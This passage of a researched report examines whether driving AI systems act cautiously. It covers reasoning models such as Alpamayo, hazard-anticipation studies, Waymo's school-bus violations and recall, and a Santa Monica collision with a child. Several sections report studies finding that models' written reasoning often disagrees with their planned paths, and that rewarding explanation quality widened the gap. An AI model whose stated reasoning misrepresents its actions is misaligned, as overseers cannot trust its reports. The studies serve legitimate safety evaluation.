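Poutine stayed closest to the expert's path on average but added the most threats. Average distance measures only how large the deviations are, although a small one towards a cyclist can be dangerous and a larger one into an empty lane may be harmless. The Rater Feedback Score was no better at identifying threats, since 40% of the plans in its highest range still added one.

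In one scene, the expert gave way to a cyclist, but the planner did not, and neither did the path that raters had scored 10. In another, the expert stayed still for five seconds while RAP crept into an intersection with crossing traffic, and RAP's plan also scored 10. The allowances partly explain these scores, but in the cyclist scene the raters had approved a path that Sun and colleagues consider unsafe.

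The 65% figure overstates how often Poutine would cause serious danger. Many of the threats concern poor driving quality, and the labelers had instructions to count any plausible future risk. The most consistent labels came from three of the project's own researchers, who agreed on about 79% of scenes. The test is also open-loop, so it doesn't show what would have happened next. Still, it shows that small gains in the Rater Feedback Score are poor evidence of greater caution.

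### Closed-loop driving with written reasoning

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are among the most thoroughly tested driving models that reason in text. *Alpamayo-R1*, the paper on the first of these models, reports a fairly well-controlled comparison of three kinds of training data. NVIDIA fine-tuned one copy of a small model on recorded paths alone, another on paths with short labels for the manoeuvre, and a third on paths with written explanations of the driver's decisions. Each copy proposed six paths per scene, and NVIDIA measured how far the closest of the six was from the human driver's path over six seconds.

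In challenging scenes the error was 0.994 metres with paths alone, 0.928 with manoeuvre labels and 0.868 with full explanations. The explanations reduced the error by about 12%, compared with about 5% in more ordinary driving. Roughly half of the gain in challenging scenes came with the manoeuvre labels, which name what the driver did but not why. Counting only the best of six paths also understates the error, because a car can follow only one.

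NVIDIA then tested the model in 75 difficult scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. The camera images changed with the car's movements, but other road users followed their recorded paths. The car left the road in 11% of scenes with reasoning, compared with 17% without. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA presents this as a 25% reduction, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The distance driven between at-fault events also barely changed. Reasoning seems to have helped the car stay on the road, but there is no clear evidence that it made the car more careful around people.

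Seo and Joa varied the influence of the reasoning on Alpamayo 1.5 while it drove. The model builds its path in steps, each of which moves a rough plan in some direction. They calculated that direction with and without the written reasoning and combined the two:

direction = without + w × (with − without)

A weight w of 0 removes the reasoning, and a weight of 1 gives the original model. A small controller was also trained to choose the weight at every step. A run passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

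| Weight on the reasoning | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning led to more collisions, which is some evidence that the reasoning helps, but halving its influence did no harm. Each scene was run only once, so the difference between 243 and 252 passes could be due to chance. The results also don't separate rare scenes from ordinary ones. In open-loop tests, removing the reasoning made the plans slightly better.

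Pretraining on images and text is also no guarantee of robust closed-loop driving, as SimLingo's results on *Fail2Drive*'s altered routes showed.

### When the stated plan and the actual plan differ

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on what they write. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, 400 of them for testing. The scenes cover construction zones, accidents, road closures, bad weather, night driving, overtaking at over 100 km/h and some ordinary intersections.

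The model writes which actions it will take and then plans a five-second path. The researchers split the path into the first three seconds and the last two, each with one steering action and one speed action, for four in total. A small language model converts the text for each action into numbers and finds the closest standard action, such as slowing down. A set of rules works out which actions the planned path contains. The agreement score is the share of the four actions that match, and a scene counts as fully coherent only if all four do. For example, if a model writes that its lane is partly closed and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, but then plans to go straight on at the same speed, both actions count as mismatches.

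Wagner and colleagues also score the paths themselves from 0 to 10 by how closely they match several reference paths. A path earns up to 10 points for matching the expert's path, up to 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, up to 4 for not following the route instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. The table gives results for six of the ten models they tested for agreement.

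| Model | Fully coherent scenes | Matching actions | Path score | Path score if stated actions are carried out | Path score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 | Not tested |
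| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 | Not tested |

Full coherence ranged from 3% to 50% across the ten models. This measure is strict, since a model that gets each action right 56% of the time will rarely get all four right. But even counted individually, more than 40% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions did not appear in its path. The mismatch also persisted when general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

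The researchers fed the stated actions into a simple model of a car's motion to test whether the text or the path was better. This improved the score for eight of the ten models. For those eight, the actions in the text were better than the planned paths, so a developer could improve the models by making their paths follow their text.

Both Alpamayo models did worse when they followed their text. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models may be right to ignore it, but the test is biased against the text because it converts the text into simple commands, which loses detail. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion, so some of Alpamayo 2's drop from 5.06 to 4.69 may come from the conversion. The other eight models improved despite this bias, which makes their improvement more convincing.

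Removing the reasoning changed the path scores very little. The Alpamayo models' plans also remained largely sensible when the researchers made the models write nonsense. Some developers have dropped written reasoning, as in the driving model that *NoRD* (2026) describes.

Pretraining may still help. The Alpamayo models outscored three older models without written reasoning, the best of which got 3.52. Deleting the text doesn't remove what the network learned from images and words, and that knowledge may still influence the path. But the models differ in size and driving data, so the comparison can't show what pretraining contributed. The dataset has no category for children or pedestrians, and the test is open-loop.

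### Why a model that names a hazard may not slow down

Training often gives the path little reason to depend on the text. In the fine-tuning that teaches Alpamayo-R1 to reason, the loss has two parts:

L = −log p(r | o) − log p(a | o, r)

Here o is what the model observes, r is the written reasoning and a is the recorded path. One part trains the model to write the right reasoning, and the other trains it to predict the right path from the observations and the reasoning. If the images and the car's recent speed already predict the path well, the model can reduce both parts without learning to use the reasoning. It may learn to write that children could be near an ice cream truck, and separately learn that cars usually pass parked trucks at a steady speed.

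The network's design can make it easier for the planned path to disagree with the written explanation. Alpamayo's path generator can use the images directly, without relying on the text. In OneVL, a separate part of the network writes the text and the path doesn't depend on that text, so even a correct explanation can't make the car slow down.

The explanations in the training data are also limited by what the recorded drivers did. NVIDIA's labelling method starts from the driver's action and keeps only the causes that directly influenced that decision. Its labels specify an action, because general advice to be cautious is of little use to the planner. Such explanations can help a system learn from careful driving in the data, but if a driver passed an ice cream truck without slowing, the label would have no caution to explain.

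Rewarding better explanations can even widen the gap. NVIDIA gave Alpamayo-R1 further training by reinforcement learning, with another AI model grading its reasoning:

| Rewards used | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Agreement between text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

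When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the explanations improved but matched the car's paths less often. Rewarding agreement between the two corrected this, but close encounters rose slightly, and they fell clearly only when NVIDIA also penalised collisions. A car is easier to check when its driving matches its explanations, but that agreement offers no protection if the stated plan is to carry on at the same speed.

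The agreement figures in this table are much higher than those of Wagner and colleagues, but they come from an earlier version of the model, tested on different roads with a different measure. NVIDIA had also trained the model to score well on that measure by using it as a reward.

Cercola and colleagues' CARLA experiment found a similar mismatch between what Alpamayo 1.5 detects and what it plans. Models that control robots may have the same problem. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three vision-language-action models for robots on videos in which a hazard leads to visible harm. Activity inside the models changed as the harm approached, but they usually moved towards the danger at first. Much of the internal change reflected movement and altered appearance in the video, so it is weak evidence that the models recognised the danger.

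### Anticipating hazards from early signs

A careful driver who sees the car ahead brake may suspect an obstacle before it comes into view. Liu and colleagues collected 523 driving scenes in which an early sign like this preceded a collision or near miss. The hazard became visible a median of 1.63 seconds after the sign. At 25 mph a car covers about 18 metres in that time, so acting on the sign could prevent a crash.

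PR-Reasoner trains a vision-language model to describe the scene, identify the early sign, infer the hidden risk and recommend a response. The researchers tested seven models on scenes held out from training. Another AI model graded the answers, and the grades were converted to scores from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After | InternVL3.5-2B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hazard | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
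| Avoiding unsupported hazards | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Recommended action | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The models' recommended actions improved far more than their identification of hazards. For the larger model, the gain in identification was well within the margin of error. The models may have learned to recommend slowing down without identifying the hazard. Every scene in the collection contains a real hazard, so doing this would usually score well, even though the grading penalises needless braking.

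The table shows how well Qwen3-VL-8B identified each kind of hazard. These results are more revealing, but they cover all 523 scenes, most of which were in the training data.

| Kind of scene | Scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden road user, general | 153 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Unusual object | 37 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Visible signal that implies a hazard | 75 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Hidden road user at a crosswalk or intersection | 55 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
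| Sliding vehicle | 28 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Poor visibility | 22 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Damaged road surface | 4 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The model got better at inferring hidden road users in general but worse at inferring them at crosswalks and intersections, where the danger is much the same. Liu and colleagues found that it often misjudged the car's own approach to these places, especially at higher speeds. Training on one danger can therefore fail to help with a very similar one, even when the data include examples of both, so it is far from certain that caution learned for school buses would transfer to ice cream trucks. The four road-surface scenes are too few to show much.

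Speed is another obstacle. Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.35 seconds to produce its full answer on a data-centre chip, while the median warning was 1.63 seconds, so in at least half of the scenes the hazard would have appeared before the answer. Much faster reasoning is possible, since Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds.

Liu and colleagues also gave the trained model's internal representation to a simple planner and tested the planner open-loop on a separate set of recorded drives. Its overall score rose from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100. It made more progress along the route and had fewer collisions, so it had not simply become slower. The gain suggests that the training added useful information, although the planner did not control a vehicle in this test.

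In *INSIGHT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained another model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to point to the most dangerous spot in an image. One person labelled 1,000 street images, spending at most five seconds on each, and the researchers used 900 for training and 100 for testing. Training reduced the mean squared error from 566,752 to 2,323 square pixels, which means the typical miss fell from about 750 pixels to 48 in images 1,280 pixels wide.

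The baseline makes this gain look larger than it is. Two untrained models of different sizes had exactly the same error, about what a model would get by always pointing to the top left corner. Both models probably failed to answer in the required form. A fairer baseline would be a model that always points to the middle of the road ahead. The example answers also follow a fixed sentence that gives a location but no reason, so *INSIGHT* doesn't test whether a model can identify why a place is dangerous. Chen and colleagues don't break down the results by kind of hazard, so we can't tell whether performance got worse on some kinds.

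### False alarms

A model that has learned what danger looks like can also classify safe scenes as dangerous. Choi, Lee and Song (2025) described an "overreaction problem" in a study of how vision-language models recognise emergencies in pictures. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such models overreact to ambiguous scenes.

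Richards tested CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The hazard score was the picture's highest match with any dangerous description, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, minus its highest match with any safe one, such as a clear lane ahead. A score above zero counted as a hazard. Richards then degraded 2,000 street pictures in seven ways and checked whether the classification changed.

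Covering part of the picture switched 15.3% of CLIP's verdicts from safe to hazardous and only 2.5% the other way. Most other kinds of damage mainly switched verdicts from hazardous to safe. Motion blur, for example, switched 20.1% in that direction and 4.2% from safe to hazardous. A large vehicle also covers part of the view, so a system like this might become cautious beside an ice cream truck, but it might do the same beside any parked van. Richards had no human labels to show which of the original verdicts were right, and CLIP was only classifying pictures.

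PR-Reasoner's results support the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.04 out of 1 for not naming hazards that the scene didn't support, and training raised this only to 0.26. These were dangerous scenes in which the model often named the wrong danger, so the scores don't show how often it would report a hazard on a quiet street.

A model that follows its written reasoning can also act on false alarms and other mistakes in that reasoning. In one of Seo and Joa's test scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should change lanes where no lane change was possible, and its plan followed the text and left the recorded path. Reducing the influence of the reasoning corrected the plan. But the same change could make a model ignore a correct warning about children, so developers need a way to tell good reasoning from bad before they let it control the car's speed.

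## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

The fullest public record of special-case caution failing on real roads concerns stopped school buses. Google applied for its school bus patent in 2014, so Waymo had known for more than a decade that these buses need special treatment. Yet the Austin school district counted 24 times that a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses between August 2025 and mid-January 2026. Federal documents explain some of these incidents, and in those the car had slowed or stopped for the bus before passing it.

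### The Atlanta incident

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came to a stopped school bus from a side street, facing the bus's right side. The bus's red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk well clear of the bumper. The car stopped at first, then turned briefly right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across the front, and drove down the road past the bus's whole left side. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, near students who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

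A phone video of the incident spread online. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, and that it kept a safe distance from the children. This may explain why the car started to move, since the stop arm is on the left of the bus and the car was on the right. It is a less convincing explanation for why the car then drove past the extended arm.

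NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, based on this one report. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

### Austin's cameras and Waymo's first fix

The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district searched the footage for Waymo cars only after the Atlanta incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. By October the district had found 12 illegal passes. On 29 October its lawyers asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in fines and fix the problem immediately.

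The videos show different failures. In some that NewsNation describes, the car never stopped for the bus. In others, it drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly alongside, and then passed the second. In still others, it stopped for a few seconds and then drove around the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. On South First Street on 14 November, a car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road.

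Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). It had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

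Those five violations are weaker evidence than the district thought. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November, the day of its letter, and finished on 17 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, so all five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo reassured the district too early, but these violations don't show that the update failed.

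Waymo refused to suspend service and disagreed with the district about the risk. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had stopped operating at those hours or planned to, whether it had fixed the software, and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company announced the decision on 5 December. It again declined to suspend service, saying the fixes it had already made were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

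### The recalled defect

Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system, all of which had received the new software by then. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the defect, which worked as follows:

1. The car detected a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stopped or began to stop.
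2. Other features of the software were there to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
3. While the car waited, the software predicted what the road users around it intended to do. A release dated 20 August 2025 had changed the method of prediction.
4. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car might be in the way of the school bus or of another priority vehicle.
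5. It then moved the car on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

The features in step 2 were older than the August release, but Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before. A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 to leaving early and 20 to blocking a priority vehicle. If p is the probability that the car is blocking one, the expected penalty for staying is 20p, so the car stays as long as p is below 0.5. If the old method estimates p at 0.2, the expected penalty is 4 and the car waits. If the new method estimates p at 0.6 in the same scene, the expected penalty is 12 and the car leaves. The two assigned penalties and the car's perception of the bus are the same in both cases. Waymo's report doesn't describe how its software weighed the two goals.

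A school bus could therefore trigger two conflicting special-case behaviours, staying put to protect the children and getting out of the way as a courtesy to the bus. More accurate recognition of school buses would not have resolved the conflict, because the software had to recognise the bus as a priority vehicle before it would move to avoid blocking it. The defect also fits Guan and colleagues' observation that the connections between the parts of a modular system are brittle. A change to prediction altered how the car obeyed a traffic law, and a test of the predictions alone might not have revealed the problem.

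With the remedy, the software no longer puts moving out of the way above staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. In the calculation, p therefore stops mattering while the signals are on. Waymo says the same release included other improvements to its cars' behaviour around school buses, but does not describe them.

NHTSA's recall report dates the first known event caused by the defect to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, but the two may be different events. The report gives no location. The car in the report slowed to 5 mph and then carried on, whereas NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped. Waymo says it found the event in the report through its own monitoring, while NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

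### More violations after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after 17 November, when every affected car had the new software. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* mentions a video from 1 December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 19 December a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus with its stop arm out.

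In early December the district offered Waymo its parking lot and buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. The work apparently aimed to help the cars recognise and respond to school bus signals (Texas Tribune, 2026). Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the testing. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports Waymo's statement that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and had seen "material improvement" since its software update.

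By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five of them after 14 November. That is about 0.6 a week over the eight weeks from 17 November, compared with 1.5 a week before. But schools were closed for part of those eight weeks. If holidays took up three of them, the rate was one a week when buses were running, and with counts this small the fall from 1.5 could be chance.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

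The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

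Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus on the far side of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

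The software was cautious enough to stop and request help when it was uncertain. The human agent made the error, and the design let the car proceed on one wrong answer. Waymo could have required the car to check the answer against its own cameras, or to wait whenever the two conflicted. The NTSB doesn't say in its account what the agent could see, how long the agent had to decide, or whether the car would have kept waiting without an answer. It also doesn't explain why the software was uncertain when the bus was displaying its signals in clear weather and daylight.

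The incident is relevant to Koopman's hope that remote assistance will handle the long tail of rare situations. Asking for help adds protection only if the helper is more reliable than the car's default, and the default of staying stopped for a school bus is already safe. If cars asked about 1,000 buses with active signals and agents answered 99% of the questions correctly, the ten wrong answers would send cars past buses they had correctly stopped for. Asking is still useful, because otherwise a car might wait indefinitely behind an empty parked bus.

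NHTSA had asked about this almost six weeks earlier, on 3 December. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface.

The NTSB opened its own investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January. It covers the Oltorf Street incident and similar ones in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The agency can recommend changes but cannot order them, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

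### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and why incidents had continued. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with the fifth-generation system. That is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

NHTSA wrote in its opening document that there were "a large number of reported incidents" and that most happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total is confidential. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

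Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. If true, this is the best public evidence that the cars have improved. Austin alone recorded more than one violation a week in autumn 2025, so several months of school without a citation anywhere would be a large change. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the car and report it. Waymo's own first known event, in which the car slowed to 5 mph and carried on, led to no citation.

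### What the counts cover

News reports often put these counts side by side, although they cover different periods and different things.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Passes recorded in Austin by October 2025 | NewsNation |
| 19 | Violations in Austin, 19 August to 14 November 2025 | FOX 7 Austin |
| 12 | Citations that Waymo tied to the defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
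| 24 | Alleged violations in Austin, August 2025 to mid-January 2026 | The Independent |
| 23 | Violations in Austin, as reported in late January 2026 | Blad |
| 9 | Violations in Atlanta, May 2025 to late January 2026 | Blad |
| 8 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's recall query | Bot Mutiny |

The two groups of 12 can't be identical, because Austin's run from the start of the school year in August to October, while Waymo's run from late September to mid-November. The 23 and the 24 conflict, and neither source explains why. In November 2026, Reuters still reported 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, in a story Claims Journal published as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

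The defect probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, and even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's first 19 violations remain unexplained. Some of those seven may have had the same cause without Waymo knowing of a citation. Austin's count starts on 19 August, a day before the date of the faulty release and about four weeks before Waymo deployed it widely, and Atlanta's count starts in May. Waymo's engineers also found the defect while investigating an increased rate of cars passing school buses, which suggests that some cars had passed them before the rate rose. And the defect concerns cars that slowed or stopped and then set off again, so it doesn't obviously explain the cars that never stopped.

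NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix shows that the problem continued, but not that the fix made no difference. NHTSA was counting over a long period after the fix, and the defect had been in wide use for only about two months before it. In Austin's public figures, most incidents came before the fix. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, but Austin had reported only five by mid-January. The others may have come from other cities, from later months, or from Waymo's own monitoring. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA required Waymo to report every allegation it knew of that a car had passed a school bus while children were getting on or off or the stop arm was out, with or without a citation.

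### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it told FOX 7 Austin that its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In January its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said he was confident that the cars outperformed human drivers around school buses. He said they safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that the Austin events had caused no collisions.

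People often break this law too. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. On Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations between August 2025 and the time of NewsNation's report, and Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that total. If Waymo's cars made up 1% of the traffic that met stopped buses, they broke the law much less often than people did, but if they made up 0.1%, they broke it nearly three times as often. NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and those figures would largely settle the comparison.

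The lack of collisions is weak evidence either way, because nearly all of the 42 million illegal passes must also end without one, and a few dozen passes are too few to expect any. Waymo also says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that comparison covers all of its driving, and a fleet can be very safe overall while handling one situation badly.

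Fleets and people also differ in how they respond to a ticket. An Austin school police official, Pickford, told The Texas Tribune that drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, but that "the Waymos were not learning". Cameras have helped with human drivers, and illegal passes in Austin fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, which Hafezizadeh credits to a drop in repeat offenders. After Waymo gets a ticket, every car can go on making the same mistake until engineers improve the software across the fleet. The November update took 12 days to reach all 3,067 vehicles.

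### Different buses, signals and roads

Stopped school buses vary a good deal, so the case offers some evidence about whether caution carries over from one kind of bus or road to another. The bus on Oltorf Street was a 2025 Thomas Built and the one in the incident two days later was a 2023 International, so the problem was not limited to one make. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests the company suspected that its software handled some buses' signals less well than others. The car's query on Oltorf Street supports that suspicion, because the software was uncertain about a bus whose lights were strobing. A system that has learned what active signals look like on most buses may be less certain about a pattern it has rarely seen.

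Viewing angle may have mattered in Atlanta. From the side street, the car faced the bus's right side. If Waymo is right that the lights and stop sign were hidden, the car's caution depended on cues that can't be seen from that side. A careful driver could have inferred the danger from the crossing control arm and the children getting off. Road layout also makes the task harder, because the same bus can require different behaviour on different roads. All states require drivers to stop in both directions on a two-lane road without a median, but their rules differ for wider roads and roads with medians. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by location.

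These are only clues, because the public record consists almost entirely of failures. Calculating a generalisation gap would require Waymo to report how often its cars stopped correctly for each kind of bus, signal and road. If they passed one in 1,000 stopped buses with ordinary flashing lights and one in 100 with strobes, caution would be carrying over poorly to strobes. If both rates were one in 1,000, the strobes on Oltorf Street would be a coincidence. The violations that followed the December tests are also weak evidence on whether the new data helped, because Waymo would have needed time to train and check new software before installing it in its cars.

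The case provides almost no data on caution around other vehicles, such as ice cream trucks. Austin could count violations because its buses carry cameras and Texas law makes passing them illegal. Ice cream trucks normally have no such cameras, and in most states passing one at the usual speed is legal, so a lack of caution would not lead to citations. The recalled defect would also be less likely to occur beside an ice cream truck, unless the car had stopped for it and a city bus or another priority vehicle was waiting behind. A remedy that applies to school buses with active signals would not make the car more careful around ice cream trucks.

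The videos offer some evidence of how the cars behave without the school bus rule. Waymo told KXAN, the Austin station whose reporting NewsNation carried, that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. According to the recall report, the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. On South First Street, this general caution made the car wait for the student directly in front of it, but the car moved before the student had left the road. The same caution would do even less to protect a child the car had not yet seen.

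## Children near schools, emergency vehicles, construction zones and flooded roads

School buses, which Waymo's cars have had trouble with, have standard signals, and the law says when to stop for them. Drivers also need to be careful where the signals are less definite, such as on a street full of children at drop-off time or at the edge of a flood. Regulators have examined failures in several such places, and the companies' fixes range from making the cars respond to one particular cue to keeping them away altogether.

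### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove on with no passengers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next. The car turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

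The car seems to have reacted well once it could see the girl. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), it detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA opened investigation PE26001 five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is mainly investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, rather than how it reacted. It also plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones and neighbouring areas. If Waymo designed the car to drive at 17 mph in that scene, the issue is the design rather than a malfunction.

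Waymo defends its car by comparing it with a model of a fully attentive human driver, who hits the girl at about 14 mph in the same situation. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this model only covers what happens after the girl becomes visible. It starts the simulated driver at the car's speed, so it leaves out any slowing a careful driver would have done on seeing a school, a queue and children on foot.

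A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 metres per second squared, and the car takes 0.1 seconds to react. Waymo's two impact speeds then imply that the girl appeared about 4.4 metres ahead and that the human starts braking 0.3 seconds later than the car. With those values fixed, the impact speed depends on how fast each was going when she appeared:

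| Speed when the girl appears | Impact speed, Waymo car | Impact speed, modelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | No impact | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | No impact | 5 mph |
| 12 mph | No impact | No impact |

Waymo is right that its car did better than a person driving at the same speed. But a person with the modelled reflexes who had slowed to 13 mph would have hit her no harder than the car did, and at 12 mph would have stopped in time. The car would have stopped in time if it had been going only about 1 mph slower. The calculation assumes the same distance between car and child, although a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. That probably makes little difference to the conclusion, because the car hit her near its right headlight, on the far side from the queue. She had almost crossed its path, and a car arriving a fraction of a second later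 might have missed her.

Nobody has published how fast people were driving on 24th Street that morning, so it is unclear how a typical driver would have done. The Autopian's *A Self-Driving Waymo Hit A Kid* argues that a human would probably have hit the girl too, and asks what extra caution near a school would look like, since a car that honks every 20 feet would be intolerable. The obvious answer is to drive more slowly, and College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, based on a site visit, concludes that cars should creep past the school at these times. Koopman went further in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), suggesting that a careful driver might have taken another route. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If she was visible beforehand, the car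 had a more direct reason to slow down.

College Towns also says the car was speeding, because the limit in front of the school is 15 mph when children are present. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone, so 17 mph was legal there. A car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph within those 40 feet by accelerating gently. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside the slower zone, so this is only a possibility. But if the car did speed up there, its caution was tied to the zone's boundary, even though the queue and the children continued past it.

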